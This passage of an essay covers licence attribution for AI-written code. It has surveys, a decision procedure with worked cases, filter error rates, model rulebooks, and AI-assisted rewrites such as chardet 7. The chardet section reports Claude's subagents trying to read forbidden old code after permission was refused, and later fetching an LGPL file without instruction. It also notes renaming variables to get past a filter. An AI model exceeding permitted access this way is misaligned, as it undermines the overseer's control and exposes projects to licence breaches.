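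Many of the newer figures come from companies that sell products to deal with the problem. Black Duck, which sells tools that scan code for security and licence problems, hired a research firm to survey 831 people in March 2026, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 30% said their organisation formally approved, centrally managed and actively monitored its use of AI coding assistants. Another 44% said theirs had approval policies but limited monitoring. The remaining quarter said theirs had informal guidelines or let individual developers choose their tools.

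These figures may make the companies look better than they are. More than half of Black Duck's respondents were executives or other senior leaders, and only 13% were technical contributors such as developers. Among top executives, 48% rated the quality of AI-written code as excellent, compared with 8% of technical contributors. Executives may be just as optimistic about how well their companies' policies work.

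The survey also covered how organisations track AI-written code. Automatic tags were the most common method (40%), but nearly as many respondents (38%) relied on developers to mention AI when they submitted a change for review. Another 16% used an outside tool to flag AI-written code, and 7% had no systematic method. These methods show which code AI wrote, which could help a team decide what to scan but wouldn't lead them to Ruiz. None of Black Duck's published tables deals with licences.

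Surveys by other sellers give less encouraging results. *DevLicOps* (2025), which proposes a way for companies to manage licence risks in AI-written code, cites a figure from Checkmarx, another seller of scanning tools, that only 29% of those surveyed have some form of AI governance. It also cites a figure of 60% without a formal process for assessing AI-written code. In a 2026 survey by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software packages, 93% of respondents said their organisation used AI-generated code. ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety* reports that many of them spent little time or effort tracking where their software components came from.

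All of these companies benefit if customers feel unprotected. "Governance" is also vague and could mean a list of approved tools or a check on every file. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap between Checkmarx's 29% and the 74% of Black Duck's respondents who had at least a defined approval policy.

A policy also has little effect if developers work outside it. Sonar found that, across the ten most popular AI tools, 35% of developers used personal accounts rather than employer-approved ones. The share was 17% for Copilot and 52% for ChatGPT. An employer's Block setting doesn't cover personal accounts, and its indemnity may not either. Few developers are likely to learn this from the contract, since only 11% of the AI users in the 2024 survey always read a tool's terms of service in full.

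Agents can also get around a company's policy. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that, unless the company adapts its processes, agents can make changes automatically, bypassing code review and the controls on outside libraries. A rule that relies on developers reporting their AI use at review won't catch those changes.

### Filters and warnings in practice

Figures on filter use would be a good test of how much developers' stated concern affects their behaviour. Copilot had offered a filter for more than a year and a half when Stalnaker and colleagues ran their survey, and 366 of their respondents had used Copilot, but the questionnaire had no question about whether they had turned the filter on. Black Duck published no figures on filters either, although 83% of its respondents reported active use of Copilot.

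The nearest substitute for data on licence checks is a Sonar survey question about checking code in general. Sonar found that 48% of developers completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". But a developer can check code by running the tests or reading it for bugs, so the share who look for licence problems could be far lower.

A survey also can't show what developers do when a warning interrupts their work. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of beginners using Copilot, proposed that tools should signal matches more clearly, or hide suggestions that don't meet the user's licence criteria. Both ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test how users would respond to them. A developer who has seen a GPL warning on trivial code such as FizzBuzz might ignore the next warning, even if it concerns forty distinctive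 lines, while another might delete good code out of caution.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could give developers a task for which the assistant reproduces a known function, vary the message shown with the function, and inspect the programs the developers hand in. Vendors could contribute usage data, such as how many customers choose Block and how often anyone opens a code reference. Opening a reference is only a partial measure of success, though, because a developer can read that a function is Ruiz's and still ship it without including her notice.

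## Choosing between attribution, a warning, refusal and a rewrite

Once an assistant has traced a match to Ana Ruiz, it can keep her notice with the code, warn the user, refuse to supply the code, write something different, or suggest installing her original as a library. The right choice depends partly on her licence and partly on things the assistant may not know, such as whether anyone will distribute the program.

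### How each response can fail

Attribution takes little effort, and it gives Ruiz what a permissive licence requires. But the assistant may have found a copy instead of the original, as could easily happen with Lundblad's byte-count method, and people are unlikely to suspect that a tidy copyright line has the wrong name on it. Attribution also isn't enough for a company that wants to ship GPL code in a closed-source product.

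A warning leaves the decision to the user, who usually knows more about the project. But the user can ignore it, or never see it if an agent writes it to a log. Vague warnings are especially easy to ignore. "This code may be subject to copyright" is true of nearly all code and gives the user nothing to do, whereas a warning that names the file, the licence and the missing notice takes a minute to act on.

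Refusal is the safest response when Ruiz's terms don't fit the user's plans. But an assistant that refused every match would keep companies from using code that she released under the MIT licence so that they could use it. She also wouldn't get any credit, because the user would never hear of her.

A rewrite avoids the licence altogether if the new code really is new. But the assistant has just produced Ruiz's version, so her function is in the context while it writes the replacement. If the user only asks it to make the code different, it may just rename the variables, which can get past a filter but still leaves a copy. It's better to start again from the user's requirements, without the matching code in context, and then check the result for distinctive choices shared with the original, as well as identical text. Even this doesn't prove the new code is independent, since the model may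 have memorised the function.

The remaining option is to add the original as a dependency, so that the project installs Ruiz's published package and calls her function from there. GitHub gave this option as one reason developers want to know about matches. A package normally comes with its licence file, the project's list of dependencies records where the code came from, and later bug fixes are easy to install. This is also the best way to use LGPL code.

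Using a dependency doesn't remove the licence conditions, however. An app that includes an MIT package still has to include the package's notice, and building a GPL package into a closed app causes much the same licensing problem as pasting in the code. Somebody also has to update the package and watch for security problems, which is a lot of work to avoid copying seven lines. This option is also available only if the author has published a package.

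### Five facts to check

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, says that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its output. A decision procedure for matches therefore has to work when some facts are missing.

1. **How close and how long is the match?** The assistant should compare the two passages instead of relying on the filter's yes or no. Forty lines with the same comments and the same odd constants are strong evidence of copying, and three similar lines are not. If an agent copied the code from a file it had open, it already knows the source, so length matters much less.
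2. **Does the problem dictate the code?** A rough test is whether most competent programmers would write nearly the same thing. If they would, the assistant can supply the code and stop here, unless it knows that it copied a whole function from an open file. In that case it should keep the notice, because there is no doubt about whose it is.
3. **What is the source's licence?** This means the terms of the original, or of the earliest copy the assistant can find.
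4. **Where will the code be used?** The main question is whether anyone will distribute the program, and if so whether its source will be closed. The project may contain clues, such as a licence file or a script that prepares the program for an app store.
5. **What did the user ask for?** The user may want one particular library, or no outside code at all, or just something that works.

For a match that is close, long and not dictated by the problem, the third and fourth facts usually point to one of these responses:

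| Licence | Private use | Closed product that ships | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Supply it with the notice | Supply it with the notice | Supply it with the notice |
| GPL | Supply it with the notice and mention the terms for distribution | Leave it out and offer alternatives | Supply it with the notice if the project's licence is compatible |
| None found | Leave it out and offer alternatives | Leave it out and offer alternatives | Leave it out and offer alternatives |

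Running GPL code on a company's own server counts as private use in this table, but the Affero GPL has stricter terms for that.

The user's request can change the form of the response. Someone who dislikes comments in code can have the notice in a separate file, and someone who wants no outside code can have a rewrite. But only Ruiz can waive her conditions.

If the assistant doesn't know whether the program will ship, it should prefer the response that is easiest to undo. A user can delete an unnecessary notice in seconds, but finding unmarked GPL code a year after a release may take weeks. The assistant can also make its advice conditional ("if you distribute this, you'll need to...") instead of stopping to ask.

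The five cases below all involve a company that sells a closed-source recipe app.

### A trivial loop

A developer at the company asks for a function that displays download sizes. The assistant writes the same loop as Ruiz's `human_size`, and the filter reports a match. The two functions are nearly identical, but they are short and the task dictates almost all of the code, so the assistant should supply it without a notice or a warning:

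> Here's a function that turns a byte count into readable text. It uses units of 1,024 bytes.

In the recipe app, a notice would credit Ruiz with a loop that many people have written, and the company would have to carry her licence text because of a guess. If the assistant added a notice for every ordinary loop, the notices that matter would also be harder to spot. Deciding when to add one does require the assistant to make a legal judgement, and a cautious lawyer might prefer a notice every time, since Google infringed copyright with nine ordinary lines of Java. But the same programmer had worked on both versions of that function, so copying was a much better explanation than coincidence.

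### A 40-line MIT function in a closed product

The developer next asks for code that converts kitchen measures into grams. The assistant produces 40 lines that closely match `measures.py`, which Ruiz published under the MIT licence. Her function contains her own estimates for a knob of butter, a glug of oil and thirty other measures. The task didn't require those numbers, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

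The assistant should supply the function with her notice:

> This function closely matches `measures.py` by Ana Ruiz, which is under the MIT licence. You can use it in a closed app if you include her copyright notice and the licence text. I've added both to `THIRD_PARTY_NOTICES.txt`, so your build needs to include that file.

Attribution is the better default because Ruiz's condition is so easy to meet, and a quick rewrite would probably keep her estimates and remove only her name. A real rewrite would require somebody to estimate quantities such as the weight of a knob of butter again. The company might reasonably prefer 40 lines of its own to a permanent obligation to somebody it has never heard of, and it can have those lines if it asks.

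If Ruiz has published `measures.py` as a package, the assistant should mention that too. A dependency is easier to justify for forty lines that include a table of estimates she may later correct than for a seven-line loop.

### A GPL function in the same product

Now suppose that Ruiz published the same function under GPL-3.0. Her notice is no longer enough, because the company plans to ship the app and keep its source closed. The assistant should leave the function out and explain why:

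> The closest match I found is Ana Ruiz's `measures.py`, which is under GPL-3.0. If you ship it as part of your app, you'll have to release the whole app under the GPL, so I haven't added it. I can write a converter from a table of weights you supply, or look for a library with a permissive licence. You could also ask Ruiz for a separate licence.

The assistant has declined only to put the function into the app as the user described it. The user could fairly object that this blocks a lawful use, since the company may want the function only for an internal test or may be about to open up its source code, and the GPL allows both. If the user explains that the code is for an internal test, the assistant can supply it with the notice and a reminder about distribution. Refusing first is safer because one more message can correct a mistaken refusal, while wrongly inserting the function could affect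 the licence of the entire app.

If the assistant writes a new converter, it should work from the company's own weights, since Ruiz's numbers may be the most distinctive part of her function.

### A match with no known licence

If Ruiz published `measures.py` with no licence, nobody at the company has permission to ship it. The assistant should leave the function out, offer to write another and make it easy to ask her:

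> I found almost the same function in a public repository, but I couldn't find a licence, so I haven't added it to your app. I can write a converter from your own table of weights. If you'd prefer the original, you could send the author this message: "I'd like to use `measures.py` in a recipe app that my company sells. Would you consider adding a licence to the repository, such as MIT?"

This policy wastes some useful code, because some of these authors would gladly have agreed to its use. But the assistant can't tell whether an author forgot to add a licence or meant to keep all the rights. The company also needs something to show a customer who scans the app and asks about the file, and a short email from Ruiz would be enough.

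When the assistant finds that its code only partly resembles a file of unknown origin, it can reasonably supply the code and mention the similarity.

### A request to strip licence headers

Finally, the developer asks the agent to remove the licence comments from every file in a folder because they clutter the code. The company wrote twelve of the files. The other five came from outside projects and have other people's copyright notices at the top. The agent should do the part of the job that is the company's to decide:

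> I've removed the headers from the 12 files your company wrote. The other five come from outside projects whose licences require you to keep the notices, so I left those files unchanged. If the notices get in the way, I can set your editor to fold them.

Removing the headers from all seventeen files without comment would be much worse than carrying out only part of the user's clear instruction, because the company would be in breach of five licences and might not find out until someone complained. *Doe v. GitHub* would offer little protection, since the agent would be removing the notices from existing copies. Doing only part of the job may seem disobedient, and the company might have bought a separate licence that lets it remove the headers. If so, the user can tell the agent, which can then finish the job.

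The reason for the request matters if the user gives it. If a developer wants the headers gone so that nobody can tell where the code came from, the assistant should refuse to help hide the copying, but it can still offer to replace the five files with code the company is free to use. If a developer wants a smaller download, the assistant can often solve the problem by leaving comments out of the compiled version and shipping the notices in a separate file.

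### How often a warning is right

These cases apply only when the match is real. A filter also flags ordinary code, and because real copies are rare, most of an accurate filter's flags can still be wrong.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions and 10 are true matches, meaning distinctive code copied from someone else. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the true matches and wrongly flags 2% of the other suggestions.

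- It catches 9 of the 10 true matches and misses one.
- It also flags 2% of the other 990 suggestions, which is about 20.
- The user therefore sees about 29 warnings, of which 9 are right, or 31%.

In general, if *p* is the share of suggestions that are true matches, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other suggestions that it wrongly flags:

share of warnings that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

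The result depends heavily on *p*, which varies with the work. According to ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*, GitHub said in 2023 that it almost never saw a match in an existing application, although nearly empty files produced far more. In the next table, the detector stays the same and only the number of true matches changes. All the figures are made up.

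| Setting | True matches in 1,000 suggestions | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing application | 1 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 4% |
| Mixed work | 10 | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| Nearly empty files | 100 | 90 | 18.0 | 83% |

The same warning deserves much more attention in a new project than in an old one, so a tool could require stronger evidence before it interrupts someone editing an established program.

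Making the detector more sensitive would do little to increase the share of warnings that are correct. Catching all 10 true matches in the middle row would raise it only from 31% to 34%, while cutting the false flags from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%. The second question in the procedure, whether the problem dictates the code, should therefore improve the warnings more than a more sensitive detector would, provided the assistant answers it well. A careless check would also discard some true matches.

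A 31% success rate may still be good enough for a warning, though it's a weaker basis for discarding code automatically. With a warning, the user looks at about two harmless passages for each real copy, which is worth the effort if the real one is GPL code about to go into a closed-source product.

### Blocking or informing

With the detector in the middle row, a product that blocks every match by default deprives the user of 29 suggestions, about 20 of them harmless. If the default is instead to allow matches and inform the user, the user keeps all 29 but has to read the notices.

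Copilot offers both settings. GitHub says the Block setting hides near matches to public code as well as exact ones. Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, a training page, recommends blocking to reduce the risk of taking in insecure or non-compliant code. A later copy of the page also links the setting to Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims, which gives companies a financial reason to choose Block.

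The best argument for blocking is that it works even if nobody is paying attention. A small company with no one to read licences may never act on a code reference, and for that company a lost suggestion is probably better than an unnoticed GPL function.

But Copilot's Block setting discards matching code whatever its licence. It would discard both the GPL and MIT versions of `measures.py`, even though the company could use the MIT version by adding a notice. GitHub generates references only when matches are allowed or the product can't block them, so a user on Block wouldn't learn that Ruiz's library exists. After a block, the next suggestion may also be the same function with enough changes to pass the filter.

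Blocking can also get in the way of routine work. *Disabled "Suggestions Matching Public Code"*, a page of advice for Copilot users whose employers block matches, lists "Generate a pom.xml for this workspace" as a bad prompt, even with "without using public code" added. A `pom.xml` file tells Maven, a Java build tool, how to build a project, and much of it is the same from one project to the next. The page suggests asking for the file without its dependency and build sections, then adding those separately. This is one person's advice, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but a user who has to assemble a standard file in pieces gains no legal protection from the extra work.

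GitHub conceded in 2022 that blocking matches "doesn't address all use cases", and planned to let developers sort them by licence and date. Unlike a simple block, informing users of matches lets them deal with conflicting licences themselves.

Other products tend to inform the user. Gemini Code Assist does so by default, as does Amazon Q in most editors, and Copilot's cloud agent does so even if the company has chosen Block.

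Informing the user seems the better default for an assistant that can add the notice to the project, because most of the work is done by the time the user reads the message. It's a poor default if the reference goes to a log that nobody opens. Treating permissive and non-permissive matches differently, as Tabnine does, makes more sense than either setting alone. For a closed-source product, a sensible policy would add notices to permissive matches and hold back GPL and unlicensed matches until a person decides what to do with them. It would also leave conventional code alone, since it causes most of the false alarms.

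### What AI companies' published rules settle

Some AI companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, but the guidance on creators' rights in these documents is too general to settle much about the five cases.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. This was a root-level rule, so neither users nor companies building on the models could override it. In one of OpenAI's two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that isn't in the public domain, and the model declines but offers to discuss the song's themes. In the other, the model refuses to bypass a newspaper's paywall.

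Neither example involves code, and neither fits open-source code well. A songwriter usually wants people to pay for the lyrics, but Ruiz has already given everyone permission to copy her MIT function if they keep the notice. A model that treated `measures.py` like song lyrics would refuse to copy the function when it should copy it with attribution.

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Keeping an author's notice with copied code is a good candidate for such a norm, since most developers support it in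 principle.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar in practice to the previous version, with the ranking of instructions largely unchanged. He noticed more emphasis on using root-level rules to prevent lawbreaking. OpenAI also moved and reworded many passages, so anyone relying on the rule about creators should read the current text.

A rule about obeying the law helps most with the GPL case, but only if the model has information that the company will ship the app. It doesn't help decide whether a loop is too ordinary to need a notice. Mowshowitz also mentions a new instruction not to get round restrictions by indirect means. For an agent to rename Ruiz's variables just to pass a filter would come very close to that.

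The October 2025 version gave more guidance relevant to the request to strip headers. It told models to refuse if a user revealed an illicit purpose, to assume good intentions if the purpose was unclear, and never to decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intent. The response to the recipe company fits these rules because the agent can rely on the names in the headers and doesn't have to ask why the developer wants them removed. The October version also told models to assume that users had the right to supply the text they pasted in, but only as part of a rule about translating or reformatting sensitive material. That rule didn't override OpenAI's other rules, so it didn't give models general permission to remove notices.

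*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character may work better in cases that no rule covers, but customers will find it harder to predict whether the notice will end up in the file. They would learn more by testing the product on the five cases.

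Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft about keeping humans in control of very advanced AI. It can't yet explain how any current tool behaves, because the company means it to guide models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

Published rules also cover only part of what a user gets. OpenAI says its Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so a filter or an employer's Block setting can change the result whatever the model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

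More specific examples would help. OpenAI says it likes to choose examples near the boundary between two decisions, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers. The recipe app would make a harder pair, in which a user asks for the same 40-line function for the same closed product, but the original is under MIT in one case and the GPL in the other. The model should supply the MIT version with Ruiz's notice and leave the GPL version out. Supplying the code without a notice would be wrong in both cases.

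## Rewriting licensed code under another licence

A company that wants to use Ana Ruiz's GPL code, or a whole GPL library, but can't accept the licence terms may ask an assistant to rewrite it so that the GPL no longer applies. Copyright law allows this if the new program takes only ideas and behaviour from the old one. That is hard to prove, but engineers had a method for doing so long before language models.

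### The traditional clean room

In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification alone. Hanmongkolchai gives the best-known example, Phoenix Technologies' clone of the IBM PC's BIOS (its built-in start-up software).

The separation keeps the original text away from the people writing the new code. It also gives them evidence in court, because if they never had access to the original, any similarity has to come from the specification or the task. The specification therefore needs checking too, since a list of every function in order, with its variable names, could carry the first author's choices into the new program. A list of inputs and expected outputs passes on facts about behaviour instead.

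The law doesn't require a clean room. A programmer who has read the original code can still write a replacement that doesn't infringe, but will find it harder to prove that it doesn't. Using an assistant makes this harder still, because the original may have been in the training data of the model that writes the replacement.

### chardet 7

The best-documented AI rewrite so far is of chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's C++ code in 2006, and it carried Mozilla's licence, the LGPL. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012, and people download it more than 130 million times a month. The LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library. In 2021 Blanchard wrote that he would change the licence if he could (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

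In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. Claude had written it from his specifications in five days. He also had technical reasons for a rewrite, since the old design got slower with every language he added. He reports that the new version is more accurate and 41 times faster.

Blanchard tried to follow the clean-room method, though he calls the result an approximation. He had known the old code for over a decade when he wrote the specifications. Claude started from an empty repository, and Blanchard told it not to use any GPL or LGPL source code or look at the existing chardet code. Claude could run only git commands without his approval.

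He later published the session transcripts, with a log of each time old code entered Claude's context. Some of that code came from subagents, helper agents that Claude starts for part of a task.

| Date | Old files | Why Claude read them | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard asked | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard asked | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
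| 26 February | `__init__.py` | Blanchard asked for a comparison with old versions | Names and types of parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Subagents fetched them without being told to | A threshold, a table of encoding names, default settings |

On the first day, a subagent had tried to list the files in Blanchard's own copy of the old code. He refused permission, then refused again when it tried a different command. The attempts stopped after he moved the empty repository to a folder away from the old one. Two days later, while checking how some of the old settings behaved, subagents read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` through a tool connected to GitHub.

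Blanchard describes this as the biggest exposure in the project. In his defence, he says that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was only adding compatibility with old settings. He also says that git, the version control system, credits him with 510 of the 567 lines. The timing is the better argument, because git credits a line to whoever last changed it, which doesn't show who designed the file. Blanchard also accepts that the file contains architecture inherited from Mozilla.

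The log also shows an error in his first reply to Pilgrim, where he wrote that he had started "with no access to the old source tree". Corbet reports that the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude had accessed the LGPL code at one point. Without transcripts, the two sides would probably still be arguing about what Claude read.

### What Claude remembered

Blanchard also tested what Claude knew about chardet without any files or web access. Claude described the old design in detail, including the tables that check whether a byte sequence is valid in each encoding and the statistics that break ties. But it got the class hierarchy and a confidence formula wrong, left out several components, and invented names such as `ME_ONE` for states that have only numbers in the source.

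Blanchard concludes that Claude had learned the design thoroughly but wasn't a reliable copy of the code. The errors are weak evidence for his further claim that a model can't reliably reconstruct exact code from its training, because a model might describe a file badly and still reproduce parts of it when writing code. Ding and colleagues measured the 98% overlap in code that a Claude model wrote from a specification in an empty workspace, which is very close to Blanchard's set-up. A better test would have been to give Claude the first lines of some old functions and compare its continuations with the originals.

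### The similarity figures

Blanchard compared versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 with two plagiarism checkers. JPlag ignores variable names and formatting, and Copydetect uses winnowing.

| Tool | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| JPlag | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| Copydetect | 3.30% | 59.21% |

The 59% is the least worrying of the four figures. It comes from a three-line file that starts the program from the command line, and most Python packages have a very similar file. JPlag found three matches with a total of 47 tokens. One was a block of import statements, another was routine command-line code, and the third paired a list of language codes with unrelated settings.

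JPlag's 0.04% average similarity is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because the two versions differ so much in size. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, mostly generated language data, and version 7.0.0 has about 4,000, so the average would be only about 3% even if Claude had copied all of version 7 from version 6. In Blanchard's own results, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of only 3.30% and a maximum of 80%, although the detection code hardly changed between them. The maximum measures the overlap against the smaller program, so the 1.30% maximum for versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 is better evidence, and it is very low.

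Blanchard also reports that git attributes no lines in version 7 to Pilgrim, down from 1,207 in version 6. This adds little evidence that version 7 is independent of Pilgrim's code, because git attributes new lines to whoever commits them. It attributes all 3,931 lines of a program that Claude wrote to Blanchard, and it would also attribute a close paraphrase of Pilgrim's code to him.

Blanchard is a party to the dispute, and he chose the tools and interpreted the results himself. But he was open about the awkward parts, and anyone can download both versions and repeat the tests. The more serious limitation is that the tools compare text. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A checker would find little similarity, but most people would still say the translation derived from the original. Copyright can also protect parts of a program's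 structure, which neither tool measures.

Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is therefore more useful than his percentages. The old program ran dozens of components side by side, each keeping its own confidence score. The new one puts the text through 12 stages in sequence, eliminating encodings as it goes, and uses different scoring methods.

Some overlap remains with `universaldetector.py`, the file that the subagents read. Copydetect measured 10% similarity between it and a file in the new version. Part of the overlap is the public interface, which Blanchard kept so that existing programs would still work. The rest includes a way of counting empty bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says any encoding library would need these, and he's probably right about the counting. Copyright doesn't protect the individual facts in the table, though a court might ask who selected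 them.

### Pilgrim's objection and the replies

Corbet reports that Pilgrim said the maintainers had "no such right" to change the licence. The LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL. In Pilgrim's view, calling version 7 a complete rewrite made no difference, because the people responsible had "ample exposure" to the original and hadn't used a clean room.

Several commentators took his side. OSnews' *the great license washing has begun* said that everything about the rewrite "feels like a license violation", which is more a reaction than an argument. Other critics argued that a low similarity score doesn't prove independence, because a model can easily rewrite a program in a different style, and that Claude's training data almost certainly included every earlier version of chardet. They also worried that, if this is allowed, anyone could have a model describe a copyleft program,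 have a fresh session write a new version from the description, and release the result under the MIT licence.

Some of the anger was about the name. Corbet suggests that a new library called "detectchar" with the same interface would have drawn far less objection. Blanchard agrees, but says he kept the name so that users would get a faster and more accurate version without doing anything. Keeping the name doesn't affect whether the code is derivative, but projects with automatic updates could have received a different program under a different licence without noticing.

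Blanchard's main reply to Pilgrim was that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". His later account quotes several people in support:

- The programmer known as antirez, who created the Redis database, called a clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation".
- Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting an AI-written program over legal risk if somebody has verified that it has low similarity to other works.
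- Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer, said that the question was whether the old architecture had survived. He accepted that a new licence could be lawful if the architecture was really new.

Blanchard chose these quotations, so they don't show what most lawyers or programmers think. Jun's test is also stricter than Perens's, because a program can have low textual similarity and still keep the old architecture.

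Blanchard also relies on Sony v. Connectix, in which the Ninth Circuit found fair use even though Connectix had copied Sony's BIOS while developing its own product. The finished product contained no infringing material. The case supports his view that exposure alone doesn't decide the matter, but it didn't involve AI, and he acknowledges that no court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

Pilgrim is right that this wasn't a clean room, but exposure to the earlier code proves only access to it, not copying. The LGPL covers version 7 only if version 7 contains protected expression from the earlier versions, which would be hard to show on the evidence Blanchard has published. An independent expert's comparison of the two structures would be better evidence than another similarity score.

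On 5 March 2026, Corbet reported that nobody was backing down. He expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work. Blanchard has since moved chardet from MIT to 0BSD, which doesn't require people to keep a notice. He says this avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-written code. The change doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection, because Blanchard can't give away rights he doesn't own. Neither account mentions a lawsuit or a settlement. A company that wants to avoid the dispute can keep using version 6 under the LGPL, though it is slower and less accurate.

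### A wall between two models

One possible solution to the training problem is to give the second team's job to a model that has never seen restricted code. Hanmongkolchai tested this in 2025 using the clean-room method, also called a "Chinese wall". A strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each task and the existing code, then added comments explaining what to change. A weaker model received the commented code and the task description, and wrote the edit.

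He tried three weaker models. Comma was trained only on openly licensed and public domain text. Starcoder2 Instruct was trained on permissively licensed code and code with no stated licence. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what it used to train Phi-4, so the Phi-4 results can show whether the method improves performance but not whether it keeps out restricted code.

The test used CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python editing problems. Each model made 20 attempts at each problem. These are the shares of attempts that passed all the tests when the instructions were detailed:

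| Model writing the code | Alone | With Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9% | 21% |
| Starcoder2 Instruct | 35% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 69% |

Gemini by itself scored 58%. The comments helped all three models, but Comma, which had the strictest training data, still failed nearly four times out of five. Small models have improved since 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what a carefully trained model could do now.

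The experiment measured whether the code worked, not whether it was legally independent of the original, and Hanmongkolchai doesn't claim that it was. Some of his sample outputs suggest that material from the original code gets into the new code despite the separation between them.

In one sample, the task was to check passwords for special characters. Gemini's comments included a string of 14 punctuation marks as an example, and all three weaker models copied it exactly into their code. Nobody owns a list of punctuation marks, but if Gemini had been working from Ruiz's `measures.py` and had included her weight for a knob of butter in its comments, the weaker models would have copied that number into the new program in the same way.

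An earlier trial used the Quake square-root function, with comments written by GPT-4o mini. The comments mentioned "a magic number" without giving its value. Starcoder2's code was less like Quake's with the comments than without them, but it wasn't based on the comments alone. It included the right number, `0x5F3759DF`, so the model must have already learned the algorithm. Comma didn't seem to have learned it, and its code didn't work with or without the comments.

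A model trained only on permissively licensed code could still memorise Ruiz's MIT-licensed function and reproduce it without her copyright notice. Hanmongkolchai wanted a model trained entirely on public domain material but knew of none good enough to use. He also warns that people often republish code under the wrong licence, so a training set labelled permissive can contain GPL code.

### Asahi Linux moves to the GPL

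Blanchard used an AI rewrite to drop copyleft. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own chips, had published most of its code under the MIT licence so that other systems could use it. In November 2026 the project adopted copyleft, partly because other people were using AI to rewrite its code.

Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) announced that the project is moving all its repositories to version 2 or later of the GPL. In the explanation quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the developers said they were doing this because outsiders had tried to hijack their work, replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple's chips. In extreme cases, they said, people had taken code for unfinished features from developers' personal copies and published it without credit, or "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin". Linuxiac's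 *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reported in mid-November that the move wasn't yet complete.

The MIT licence allows closed commercial versions, but Prakash (2026), in *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, points out that removing the notice already breaks it. The developers' statement that MIT "explicitly allows this" is therefore only partly true. Prakash also asks why people who ignored MIT would obey the GPL. He answers that the GPL makes it unlawful to build a closed commercial product on the code, and that copying is easier to spot when a product's source has to be public.

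Prakash also notes that the developers didn't name anyone or explain whether past contributors had agreed to the change. He mentions two recent forks of Asahi's work that use AI, but he doesn't accuse either of laundering code. One of them, Gravity Linux, is open source, sells nothing and discloses its use of AI.

People who received the code under MIT before the change can generally keep using it on those terms. Some files may already have offered a choice of licences, since the sample header in Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy* reads `GPL-2.0+ OR MIT`. For files like that, the change only removes the MIT option from future versions.

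Developers of the BSD systems, a family of operating systems similar to Linux, have criticised the change, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. Sharing code with them was one of Asahi's main reasons for choosing MIT. OpenBSD's support for Apple's chips relies on m1n1, Asahi's bootloader (the program that starts the operating system). OpenBSD Handbook's *m1n1-1.5.2* (2026) lists m1n1 as a separate package, and OpenBSD could probably go on distributing a GPL version that way. Copying new Asahi drivers into OpenBSD's permissively licensed kernel would be a bigger problem, because the combined work would have to be distributed under the GPL. The BSD developers may therefore lose the use of Asahi code because of what other people did, even though they had used it properly themselves.

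### Cheap rewrites and copyleft

Copyleft has always allowed independent rewrites. The GNU project, which created the GPL, began by reimplementing Unix. But a rewrite used to take a team months, so companies often found it cheaper to follow the licence. Much of copyleft's practical strength came from the cost of rewriting. Blanchard accepts that cheap rewrites are "genuinely disruptive" to copyleft. Corbet expects more people to try them if chardet's new licence stands, and thinks they could eventually threaten every kind of software licence.

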